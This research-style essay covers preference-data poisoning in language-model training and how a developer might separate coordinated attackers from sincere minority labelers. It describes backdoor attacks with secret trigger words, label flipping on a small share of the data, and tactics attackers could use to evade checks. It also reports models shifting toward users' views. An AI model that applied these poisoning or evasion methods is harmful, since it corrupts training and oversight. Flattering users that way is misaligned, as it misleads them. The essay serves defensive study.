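Suppose an independent survey finds that 5% of the population prefers answers like B. If the developer drew 1,000 labelers at random from the same population, about 50 should choose B, and the number would usually fall between 36 and 64. A count of 50 would make a large group of attackers unlikely. If 150 chose B, chance would be a very unlikely cause, but the excess could come from fake accounts, a different wording of the question or a higher response rate among people who prefer B.

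If the labelers volunteered, a match with survey results is much weaker evidence. The number of volunteers who choose B depends on who heard about the project and cared enough to join, so 50 such volunteers could all be dissenters or all be attackers. Attackers can also read the surveys, and they have good reason to imitate a view that people really hold.

A view's absence from a survey is weak evidence that nobody holds it. A survey of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. People may hide an unpopular view from an interviewer, and few surveys ask about anything as specific as how a chatbot should describe a small religion.

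Comparing a group's preferences with survey results may do little to change a developer's mind about whether the group is sincere. Suppose the developer starts with even odds and expects 30% of sincere groups and 20% of attacks to match something in a survey. A match then raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 60%, and finding no match lowers it to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but the effect will be small whenever most sincere tastes are too specific for surveys and many attackers imitate real tastes.

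### What the checks cost dissenters

Labelers who fear being identified, because their labels reveal a religion, a sexual orientation or opposition to a government, may refuse to take part if the developer asks for a passport. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter checks would shut out legitimate contributors to Community Notes. For preference data, the people who leave may be the ones whose views are hardest to learn from anyone else.

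Developers also have reasons to limit what they record. Zhang and colleagues wanted the Community Alignment data to be anonymous and impossible to trace to an individual. Some released datasets contain even less. HelpSteer2 has combined scores without annotator identifiers, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes, so nobody can use the released file to look for accounts that worked together.

One compromise is to separate names from labels. A labeling company could check that each person is real and give them a random code, and the developer would receive only the codes and the labels. The developer could then group labels by person without learning anyone's name, while the company would know the names but not the choices. Labelers would still have to trust both organizations, because a court order or a leak could link the two records. A long series of choices may also identify someone without a name,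 so the developer should change the codes between projects.

Even without names, minorities can come under suspicion for what they share. Fifty labelers who speak the same language may work for the only contractor that hires in it, use the same office network and start work at the same time. Relatives may share a laptop and a bank account. If these people also prefer B for cultural reasons, their shared networks, schedules, devices and accounts will all correlate with their labels.

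An investigator can guard against this mistake by comparing the labelers' choices with those of others who share their background. If 400 people in an office choose A and 50 choose B, the shared network can't by itself explain why the 50 differ, and it isn't evidence that they are fake. If everyone in the office chooses B, the cause could be a shared culture or a supervisor's instruction, and network records can't show which.

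## Evidence from further questions, checked answers and trial training

When the developer can't tell from records why a group of labelers chooses B, it can show them the same pair again, ask why they prefer B, or ask how many other people they think would choose B. It can also check a few of their answers, or train one model with their labels and another without them. All of these methods catch some bad labels, but attackers who know which method the developer uses can often prepare for it.

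### Asking again

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to test whether a label reflects a settled preference. The developer can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about a different item that raises the same issue. Swapping the positions of the two answers exposes workers who always click the one on the right. People without an opinion may answer differently a week later. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions, scoring it 10, 50 and 100.

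For routine use, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per labeler. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. But even at 8%, a labeler has to judge nearly 190 items to reach 15 repeats. Most participants in Community Alignment and PRISM made far fewer comparisons than that, so the test suits labelers who do a lot of work for the same developer.

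Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results a lot. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. A developer who used this filter to remove careless work would also end up with a stricter panel.

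This filter judged a person's consistency by how much their ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of prompts. It didn't use repeated questions. A careful person who sees a big difference between mild and serious invasions of privacy can therefore look inconsistent. An attacker who rates every privacy prompt as harmless has no variation on that theme and gets the best possible score.

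Disciplined attackers also answer repeated questions consistently, because they only have to follow their instructions again. Suppose the 50 labelers who choose B are attackers with a script, and the developer removes the less consistent half of all 1,000 labelers. All 50 remain, and their share doubles from 5% to 10%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss attackers, but they warn that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label, since a person can interpret the question in the same odd way every time.

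Rewording is more useful against a backdoor. Suppose attackers choose the harmful answer only when a secret word appears in the prompt. The developer can reword the prompt and ask the same labelers again without knowing the word, because rewording will usually remove it. If the attackers then switch to the safe answer, their choice depends on a meaningless word, which is hard to explain. If they keep choosing the harmful answer, they are voting for it on ordinary prompts, where honest labelers can outvote them.

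### Asking for reasons

A developer can test a labeler's written reason. If a labeler says that B is better because it is shorter, the developer can show them a long answer in B's style next to a short one in A's. A sincere labeler should usually choose the short one, while someone told to favor B's style may not. People often misjudge their own reasons, though, so one mismatch doesn't show that the labeler lied.

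Attackers can prepare reasons as easily as labels, and they can use a language model to word the same reason in fifty different ways. But people from one religious community may also explain their choices in almost identical words because they learned them in the same place. Reasons are probably most helpful when the developer uses them to choose the next question, since attackers then have to stay consistent with the reasons they gave when they judge pairs they haven't seen.

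### Asking what others will say

Economists have looked for ways to pay people for honesty when nobody can check their answers. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score of an answer = log( actual share / average predicted share )

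The average here is a geometric mean. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that the method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. People who prefer B usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than people who prefer A. Those who prefer B should therefore expect the average prediction for B to be too low, and B to earn a good score.

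In the running example, suppose everyone initially thinks the share of people who prefer B is either 5% or 1%, with equal probability. Those who prefer B treat their own taste as evidence that it is less rare. By Bayes' rule, they give the higher figure a probability of 5/6 and predict a share of 4.3%. Those who prefer A give the higher figure a probability of just under 1/2 and predict 3.0%.

If the true share is 5%, the average prediction for B is about 3.0%, so B scores log(5/3.0), or about 0.51, while A scores −0.02. If the true share is 1%, B scores −1.09 and A scores 0.02. Nobody knows in advance which is true, so each person has to weigh the two cases by their own beliefs:

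| | Expected score for saying A | Expected score for saying B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Person who prefers B | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even though one belongs to a small minority. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would give dissenters a reason to hide their view. The full method also scores the predictions. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that this second score is highest when a person's prediction matches the actual shares exactly.

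The incentive disappears if everyone knows how common each preference is. If all 1,000 labelers know that exactly 5% prefer B, they all predict 5%, and both answers score zero. Members of a well-known minority may be close to this situation.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 71 names and terms they recognized. The researchers had made up 24 of the items. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth serum scores got $25 each, and in a control group, a randomly chosen third did. The truth serum group claimed to recognize fewer invented items and about as many real ones. This held even when the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item a participant claimed to recognize.

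That is encouraging for individuals who have a small reason to lie, but claiming all 24 invented items would have earned only $2.40, and someone paying labelers to change a commercial model could offer much more. The researchers also told participants in the truth serum group that the method rewards honesty and had been published in *Science*, which may have influenced them. In another experiment, people who received no explanation still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so the payments themselves seem to have had some effect.

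### Why collusion defeats the truth serum

The truth serum's guarantee covers one person deciding whether to lie while everyone else is honest. Suppose that all 1,000 labelers actually prefer A, but 50 of them have agreed to choose B. The 950 honest labelers don't know about the plan and predict 3.0% for B, as before. The attackers know that B will get 5% and predict that. B then scores about 0.50, and the attackers receive no penalty for their predictions. Each honest labeler's total score is about −0.03.

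So the method rewards the attackers and penalizes the honest labelers. The gains and losses balance exactly (50 × 0.50 ≈ 950 × 0.026) because the scores always add up to zero when answers and predictions have equal weight, as Mytsyk and colleagues point out. The attackers could score even higher by predicting a very low share for B, which would make their own votes look more surprising.

The attackers' profit doesn't contradict a theorem by Mytsyk and colleagues, who use the truth serum to train a language model to stop flattering users, treating several of its answers to one question as the respondents. They prove that if the whole group agrees in advance on a rule that treats the possible answers symmetrically, it can't earn a higher score for its answers than it would by being truthful. But the 50 attackers are only part of the group, and they profit because the other 950 didn't anticipate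 them. The theorem is also about payment, and attackers may be willing to lose money to get the model they want.

Related methods, such as peer prediction, have similar trouble. Peer prediction asks people to report on the same thing and rewards them when their reports fit together as honest reports would. For example, if a submitted paper is good, several reviewers should independently say so. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that honesty is an equilibrium of this method, but not necessarily the most rewarding one, so a group may do better by agreeing on what to say.

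*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) considers how to design payments that resist collusion. It assumes that a coalition will do whatever earns the most in total, regardless of the truth, and notes that coordinating can be as easy as reading a public blog that describes the most profitable lie. Such payments can work in some cases, for instance when they make honesty the only stable outcome and colluders can't pay each other. That case doesn't cover an attacker with outside money, who can pay every colluder.

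Predictions may still help an investigator who doesn't use them to set payments. Weaver and Prelec observe that people who give the same answer make varied predictions, so it would be odd if 50 labelers all predicted exactly 5%. However, attackers who expected this check could easily vary their numbers.

### Having a trusted judge check a few answers

A developer can also judge some of the items itself and trust the labelers who agree with it. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) works out how many items the developer needs to judge. In its model, a manager wants to pick the best items from a large collection. A fraction ρ of the workers are reliable, and the rest can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. Each worker rates a random selection of items. The manager rates a few items after all the workers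 have finished, so attackers can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

Reliable workers rank items in roughly the same way, so they form a large cluster. There can be at most 1/ρ separate clusters of that size, and the manager can compare each with their own ratings and keep the best one. In practice, two workers may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings using patterns across all the workers.

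Suppose the manager wants the best fraction b of the items and will accept a set whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is up to τ worse than the true best set. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the method then needs this many ratings:

each worker: 1 / (b · ρ³ · τ⁴)

the manager: log( 1 / (ρ · b · τ) ) / (b · τ²)

Neither number depends on how many workers or items there are, as long as the two grow together. With b = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the manager must give about 600 ratings if 95% of workers are reliable, and about 1,200 if only 5% are. Each worker must give about 23,000 ratings in the first case and 160 million in the second. Steinhardt and colleagues say the workers' figure could probably be lower, while the manager's is close to the minimum.

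The manager's ratings are essential when fewer than half of the workers are reliable, because attackers could then copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings exactly but apply it to the wrong items.

Charikar and colleagues call the general form of this idea semi-verified learning. The learner has a large amount of untrusted data and a few points known to come from the target distribution. They show that the number of verified points needed to choose from a list of candidate models grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Choosing among 20 models therefore takes about four times as many verified points as choosing between two.

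*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) applies this to workers who sort items into two classes or compare two items. Suppose only 20% of the workers are honest, and each of those makes mistakes on at most 1% of questions. The dishonest workers and the mistaken honest ones can never exceed 80.2% of the total, so an answer given by more than 80.2% must be right. If the majority is smaller than that, the developer asks the trusted judge and drops the workers who got the question wrong. This removes attackers who lie together on such a question, and any who answer it truthfully do no harm.

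The judge doesn't have to answer more questions as the dataset grows. But the proof holds only if the honest workers' error rate is below one sixteenth of their share, which is 1.25% in this example. People who judge chatbot answers are rarely that accurate, even when there is a right answer.

### When the judge's taste decides who is honest

These methods were designed for questions with correct answers. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of people wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A judge can overrule that majority by looking up the capital, but nobody can look up whether A is better than B.

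Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable workers as those who agree with the manager whenever the manager thinks one item is much better than another. They write that "it is not clear that" workers who disagree "should even be called reliable". This definition is reasonable when the manager is grading arithmetic. But if the manager prefers A, it makes the 50 people who choose B unreliable, however sincere they are, and if the manager prefers B, it makes the other 950 unreliable and the method would build the model from the 50.

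Zeng and Shen's procedure would have an even more drastic effect when a question is contested. Suppose honest labelers split 60 to 40 on whether a chatbot should criticize a religion. The developer asks the judge, who takes one side, and the procedure drops every honest labeler on the other side. That removes either 40% or 60% of the honest labelers, along with their labels on other subjects.

The developer can avoid much of this by asking the judge only questions that have a correct answer. A programmer can check whether code skips a security test, and a financial reporter can check whether a headline is true. Such checks could catch two of the attacks that Hillel and colleagues tested, insecure code and false financial news. They could not catch praise for Planned Parenthood or Shell unless it included false claims.

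Another option is to identify people who sincerely prefer B, perhaps through long interviews, and compare their choices on new pairs with those of the 50. This tests whether the 50 behave like real dissenters without judging whether real dissenters are right. Attackers can still pass, but only by closely imitating B's supporters, which limits what the attack can achieve.

Random checks can also miss an attack on a narrow target. An attacker who is honest on 99.5% of items and lies on the rest will look like one of the best workers. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers average quality, and a tolerance of 0.1 easily allows false labels on 0.5% of items. In experiments, flipping 0.5% of the data has been enough to plant a backdoor. To catch such attacks, a judge has to check the items that would do the most damage if their labels were false.

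### Training with and without the group

To find out how a group's labels affect a model, a developer can train one model on all the data and another without that group's labels, then compare the two. The developer should also train a few models after removing the same number of labels at random, because some differences will appear whichever labels are removed.

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers often use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing labels. They divide the total gradient from the removed labels by the curvature of the training loss. In the running example, ordinary training gives a margin of 2.94. At that margin, each label for B contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.95, and the curvature over all 10,000 labels is 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 475.

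If the developer removes one person who chose B ten times, the estimated change in the margin is 9.5/475 = 0.02, and retraining gives almost exactly the same result. If it removes all 50, the estimated change is 475/475 = 1, which would raise the margin to 3.94 and lower the predicted preference for B to 1.9%. But nobody who prefers B would be left, so retraining would push the margin up without limit and the preference for B toward zero. The method is accurate for one labeler but badly wrong for all 50 together, so it is a poor fit for questions about a group.

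If a model starts recommending insecure code, a developer can also use influence estimates to identify which labels may have contributed most, then check whether those labels came from a few accounts. Attackers can make this harder by spreading their labels over many accounts, so that each account has only a tiny influence.

### Looking inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show what more detailed tracing could look like. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one recognizable idea. From 16,384 features, they kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated highly relevant to safety. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit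 or discriminatory content.

Shi and colleagues used these features to score each preference pair by how strongly its label favors the safer answer. To test the scores, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. The table gives some results for their smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on a standard test of reward models.

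| Change to the training data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Flip 0.5% at random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Flip the top 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Flip the top 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove the lowest 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by nine points and left the chat score almost unchanged. A developer who tested only chat quality after removing a suspicious group could therefore miss how that group's labels had affected safety. The 1.9-point gain from removing low-scoring pairs is less certain, because removing or flipping labels at random moved the safety score by up to about one point.

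A developer could use the same scores to summarize a group's labels before doing a trial run. If the 50 consistently prefer answers in which the features linked to refusing dangerous requests are less active, the developer knows to examine their labels on such requests. But the method relies on the dataset's own labels to determine what is safe, counting a feature as safe if it is more active in preferred answers. Low-scoring pairs could come from attackers, careless workers, or people who sincerely think chatbots refuse too often, and the removal step would delete all of these pairs.

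Trial training can't reveal motives either, but it can show whether the choice of B matters. The developer has reason to investigate the 50 if removing them changes how often the chatbot writes insecure code, but little reason if it changes only how often the chatbot uses bullet points.

The comparison can miss a backdoor if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. Where labelers write their own prompts, the developer should therefore test both models on the suspicious group's prompts, because some of them must contain the trigger. The developer also shouldn't rely entirely on a small model for these trials. The most influential pairs can differ between models, so a group's labels may affect the full-size model in ways they don't affect the small one.

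### Which combinations cost attackers the most

Adding more tests doesn't help much if the same preparation defeats all of them. Suppose repeated questions, written reasons and predictions each catch half of unprepared attackers. If the tests worked independently, one attacker in eight would pass all three. But a single script can tell attackers what to choose, what reason to give and what share to predict, and those who follow it may pass every time. Each added test also wrongly fails more honest people, who have no script to follow. If each of the three wrongly fails 5% of them, independently, about 14% will fail at least one.

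Attackers have a harder time when a test forces them to give up part of the attack. Assigning prompts at random and repeating some in different words probably does this best. Suppose attackers want to place 200 false labels on a subject that comes up in one prompt out of 200, and each account makes 100 comparisons. If they can choose their prompts, they need two accounts. If the developer assigns prompts at random, they need about 400 accounts and 40,000 comparisons. They also have to answer the other 39,800 comparisons believably, including reworded versions of earlier ones, and those answers may be useful to the developer. Software could do much of this work, but random assignment also gives honest labelers prompts on the target subject, and they could outvote the attackers.

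Trial training works well in combination with fresh labels. The developer can train with and without the group's labels, find the pairs that account for the biggest differences, and send those pairs to new labelers drawn at random, with a trusted judge checking any factual claims. Keeping their own accounts consistent wouldn't be enough to prepare attackers for this check. They would need many more accounts to have a good chance of being drawn again, and their false claims would have to get past the judge. Labels that change the model more are more likely to be checked this way, so attackers would have to settle for a smaller effect or use more resources to protect a large one.

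Sincere dissenters would come under the same scrutiny whenever their labels made a big difference. The new labelers would usually outvote them, so the developer should compare the proportions who choose B rather than replace the old labels with the new majority's choice, which would erase the dissenters' view. If about 5% of the new labelers also choose B, the original 50 don't look unusual. If almost none do, the developer has a reason to look more closely at the 50, though they may still be sincere members of a group too small to show up in the new sample.

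## When a sincere preference may be excluded as harmful

Suppose the new labels settle the matter, and the developer becomes confident that the 50 labelers really do prefer B. It might still decide not to train the model toward B. Whether that is fair depends on the reason, and there are three that a developer could easily confuse:

- **Deceit:** the labeler misreported a preference or posed as several people.
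- **Harm:** a model that learned the preference would hurt others.
- **Unpopularity:** few other labelers share the preference.

Each reason for excluding a preference requires different evidence. Showing deceit requires information about the labelers, while showing harm requires working out what the answers would do once the model is in use. Showing that a preference is unpopular only requires counting, which may be why training methods so often rely on unpopularity. For instance, a redescending loss can discount a sensible objection to helping someone hide a camera if few labelers share it.

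Unpopularity can justify giving a small group a small share of influence, since one shared model can't satisfy everybody. But it is a poor reason for deleting the group's labels, because the group's preferences would then not be counted at all, rather than counted and outvoted.

### When sincerity makes no difference

Suppose 50 annotators prefer a response that gives complete instructions for making a nerve agent. They may be attackers, or they may be chemists who dislike refusals. Either way, a model trained on their labels would give the instructions to anyone who asked, including someone who meant to use them. The developer can therefore exclude these labels without investigating the annotators.

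Ruling out nerve agents for everyone also reduces the worst harm attackers could do by perfectly imitating a sincere group.

The developer should exclude the dangerous labels and keep the rest of what the 50 submitted, because their opinions on cooking or poetry hurt nobody. A model with no training on nerve agents may still answer questions about them, so the developer also has to block those answers, by training the model to refuse or in some other way. Even if 950 labelers wanted the instructions and only 50 didn't, the developer should exclude the labels favoring the instructions.

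### Which preferences count

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether cruel preferences should count. The question is hardest for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies everyone's preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses an example from Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority unpleasant. If everyone's feelings count, removing the minority could rank as the best policy.

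R. M. Hare replied that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. But Chang points out that the hatred doesn't have to be intense if the majority is large enough. In the running example, if 950 people mildly enjoy an answer that demeans the other 50, each of the 50 would have to mind it more than nineteen times as much as each of the 950 enjoys it for the total to be negative. Giving prejudiced preferences less weight only means that it takes a larger majority to outweigh the victims' suffering, so Chang thinks a liberal theory should leave those preferences out entirely.

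In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of goodwill. He thinks what is good for people depends on what they would prefer if they were well informed and thinking carefully. In his view, our duty to help satisfy those preferences comes from sympathy for other people, and sympathy for one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. He concludes that we should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, while still counting the same person's other preferences.

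Harsanyi's rule excluding malicious preferences depends on motives, which labels don't reveal. Many harmful preferences also involve no malice. Someone may want code without a security check simply because it is shorter. Harsanyi could still oppose training on that preference by counting the interests of people whose data would be at risk, but then he would be weighing one preference against others, not applying his rule.

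In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) distinguishes two ways to stop bad preferences from determining a decision. An output filter blocks certain results however many people want them, as legal rights usually do. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. In model training, a fixed ban on nerve-agent instructions is an output filter, and deleting labels that reward contempt is an input filter. Goodin argues that input filters are sometimes necessary because a society shows disrespect by counting a degrading preference, even if that preference loses.

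Goodin tries to justify these filters using people's own preferences. People sometimes choose in ignorance, or wish they didn't have a certain desire. They may also agree to give up meddlesome preferences if others do the same. These are fairly modest grounds, but Goodin also appeals to preferences that people hold only implicitly. He argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating people only because society recognizes their dignity, so the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should protect it. Few sadists would recognize this as something they want, and a developer could use similar reasoning to attribute almost any view to a labeler. Goodin accepts that we may eventually have to appeal to ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences.

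Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. Chang gives Dworkin's example of a white applicant who wants a law school to exclude Black students. He may want this because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that utilitarianism is appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally. Counting external preferences, which he called a form of double counting, undermines this equality because a person's chances then depend partly on whether others like or respect them.

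H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin has to prove, though he keeps a version of the distinction. Dworkin's rule would also remove kind preferences. Ng (1999) makes the related argument in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that counting people's pure concern for the welfare of others counts that welfare more than once.

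For a shared chatbot, the rule would remove far too many preferences. A labeler usually has little personal stake in the answer to a stranger's question, so most of the labeler's preferences are external, including a preference that the chatbot refuse to help a stalker. A narrower rule, which Chang credits to C. Edwin Baker, would ignore only external preferences that deny other people's equal worth. This rule better fits the cases that worried Dworkin, but someone has to decide which preferences deny equal worth.

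John Rawls was more concerned with disagreement among decent people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is hard to weigh and they have had different experiences. Since citizens are also free and equal, he thought they should settle basic political questions on terms that others could reasonably accept. On this view, a religious belief can be reasonable even though forcing everyone to live by it would be unreasonable. The main objection is that Rawls defines reasonable people partly by their acceptance of fair terms of cooperation, so anyone who rejects liberal equality counts as unreasonable by definition. He was also writing about state power, and a company's choice of training data is less coercive as long as users can go elsewhere.

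All four arguments therefore depend on someone first deciding what counts as harm, malice, equal worth or reasonableness. Harsanyi mentions an earlier distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, notes that it lacked a clear formal criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion. Goodin finds a similar gap in John Stuart Mill's principle that society should leave people alone when their actions don't affect others. Almost every action affects somebody, so Mill limited the principle to effects on interests that ought to count as rights, but this means we need to know what rights people have before we can say what harms them.

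### How much people disagree about harm

The lack of a definition wouldn't matter much if people agreed about harm in practice. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how far people agree. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. They selected 150 prompts, 64% from the three middle levels, and asked 100 people in the United States to rate every one from 0 to 100.

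Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One disputed prompt asked which tools or objects academic papers most often report in cases of self-harm. A researcher or a nurse might need the answer, but it could also help someone hurt themselves. Because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, the study doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. It does suggest that a developer can rely on broad agreement more safely at the extremes of the range than between them.

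The raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. Individual raters were still fairly predictable. After seeing one person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-5 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 points when it saw average ratings instead. A developer who wants to understand dissent about harm would therefore probably learn more by asking each person many questions than by sorting people into demographic groups.

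People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Prompts involving physical danger or crime were rated more harmful than those involving psychological or social harm. If the people who experience insults and exclusion are right about how much they hurt, a standard based on the average rater might underrate these harms compared with physical danger.

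*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) comes closer to showing the disagreement a majority vote can hide. It reanalyzes HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split only between hate speech and offensive. On each of the other 545, at least one person chose normal and at least one chose offensive or hate speech.

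Workers who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" often seem to have read the post the same way but set different thresholds for hate. They had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by at least half. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the splits.

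Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers, including one that learned each worker's labels separately. The classifiers were right on 80% to 83% of the undisputed posts but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. The one trained on majority labels was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 71% when it was wrong about posts on the line between "hate speech" and "offensive". The tests presumably treated the majority label as the right answer, so the low scores show that majority labels are hard to predict when the vote is close, not that the majority was wrong.

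The dataset doesn't record the workers' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether workers from the group a post attacked were more likely to call it hateful. On this point, Muhumuza and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Fleisig and colleagues argue that majority votes may be systematically wrong when members of the targeted group are a minority of the labelers. Accepting this argument requires a reason to trust the targeted group's judgment over everyone else's. One reason is that its members often know more about what happens to them after such remarks.

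### Four cases

**Weapon instructions.** The conclusion is the same on all four views, but Harsanyi and Dworkin can't rely on their special rules. A curious student who wants to know how to make a nerve agent has no malice, so Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't apply. The wish to know is also personal, so Dworkin's rule would keep it. Everybody else's interest in not being poisoned, which is personal too, settles the case. Rawls could add that nobody can reasonably ask others to accept that risk to satisfy their own curiosity.

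The chemists may still be right about related questions. If the chatbot refuses to explain how pesticides affect nerves, labels that favor an explanation are evidence that the ban is too broad. A developer who excluded every label mentioning nerve agents would lose this evidence.

**Safer-use advice for people who take drugs.** Suppose a user plans to take a drug tonight and asks which medicines would make it more dangerous. Most labelers prefer an answer that only urges the user not to take the drug, while 50 prefer one that also warns which medicines to avoid. The main danger is to the user, so harm to others is a weak reason to exclude the warning. That reason could be stronger if such answers led more people to take drugs, but health researchers would have to determine whether they do, because a vote among labelers can't.

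Some people who take drugs wish they didn't want to, but they can still want to survive the night, so Goodin's argument about unwanted desires supports the majority less than it may seem to. Dworkin's rule would ignore labels that express disapproval of how other people live, but it would also ignore the labels of a nurse who wants strangers to get the warning. The developer should keep the labels from the 50 unless there is evidence that including the advice does more damage than leaving it out.

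In this case, the 50 are a religious group who want the chatbot to refuse to write jokes about a sacred figure. They may be acting from reverence rather than malice, in which case Harsanyi would count their preference. Dworkin's answer depends on whose access they want to restrict, which the label doesn't show. If they only want to avoid seeing such jokes themselves, the preference is personal, and a setting on their own accounts could satisfy it. If they want nobody to be able to get one, the preference is external, and Rawls would also object to imposing a rule on everyone for reasons that only believers accept.

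A developer can ask which they mean. Even if they want the rule for everyone, calling their labels harmful would be an exaggeration, since other users would only lose a joke. It makes more sense to count the labels and let the majority outvote them on the shared default.

**A targeted group that finds offensive what most labelers accept** Suppose 950 labelers prefer an answer with a joke about an ethnic minority, and the 50 who belong to that minority prefer one without it. The harm to the minority could justify excluding the majority's labels. Harsanyi would exclude preferences that come from malice, but the developer can't tell malice from a liking for jokes. Dworkin would count the minority's wish not to be demeaned because it is a personal preference, but he would also count other people's enjoyment of the joke.

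The members' report that the joke hurts them is evidence, but it can't settle the question alone. If it could, the religious group would get its ban on blasphemy by reporting hurt too, and attackers would get theirs by pretending to be offended. One difference is that the ethnic joke demeans people, while the blasphemous one mocks a belief. That distinction helps in clear cases, but mocking a religion can also be a way of attacking the people who practice it.

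The developer should therefore treat the report as a reason to ask more members of the group, ideally ones it chooses at random. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend having members of the affected communities label such content, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. They call for proper pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental-health support.

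### A fixed floor

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes that a model should aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No group's preferences, however popular, could override these standards. Developers could still adapt the model to local customs and to many differences in values, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

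They argue partly by describing what a faithful copy of human preferences would contain. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. They also cite surveys in several Muslim-majority countries where most people support religious penalties that include death for leaving the faith. A model that followed the local majority on such questions would endorse practices that AI companies publicly reject.

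The floor can be criticized as a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defense of it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a good answer for claims that someone can check, such as financial news.

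The floor works less well for harm, which is not one of its standards. Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and a model could give accurate and honest advice about it. Competence doesn't clearly rule this out either, because they generally measure it by how well an answer serves the user's goal. They could point to the damage that physical punishment does to children, but that would require deciding that the child's welfare matters more than the parent's goal. They also say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, so a developer still needs a definition of harm from elsewhere.

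The floor doesn't settle the blasphemy case either. Where the law forbids certain content, Kazeev and Phan would have the model omit only what the law requires and disclose the omission when it can. Where no such law exists, the model could refuse or tell a joke and still be accurate, honest and lawful.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) offer a different, pluralist way to handle contested values that keeps more of the disagreement visible, though they don't discuss Kazeev and Phan's proposal. They argue that a chatbot which agrees with each user hides disagreement from all of them, even if its answers look diverse in aggregate. They say it should instead acknowledge the limits of its own view, point out where values conflict, and change its position only when the user gives it a reason. In a small test on contested questions, Claude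 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift toward the user's view and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons.

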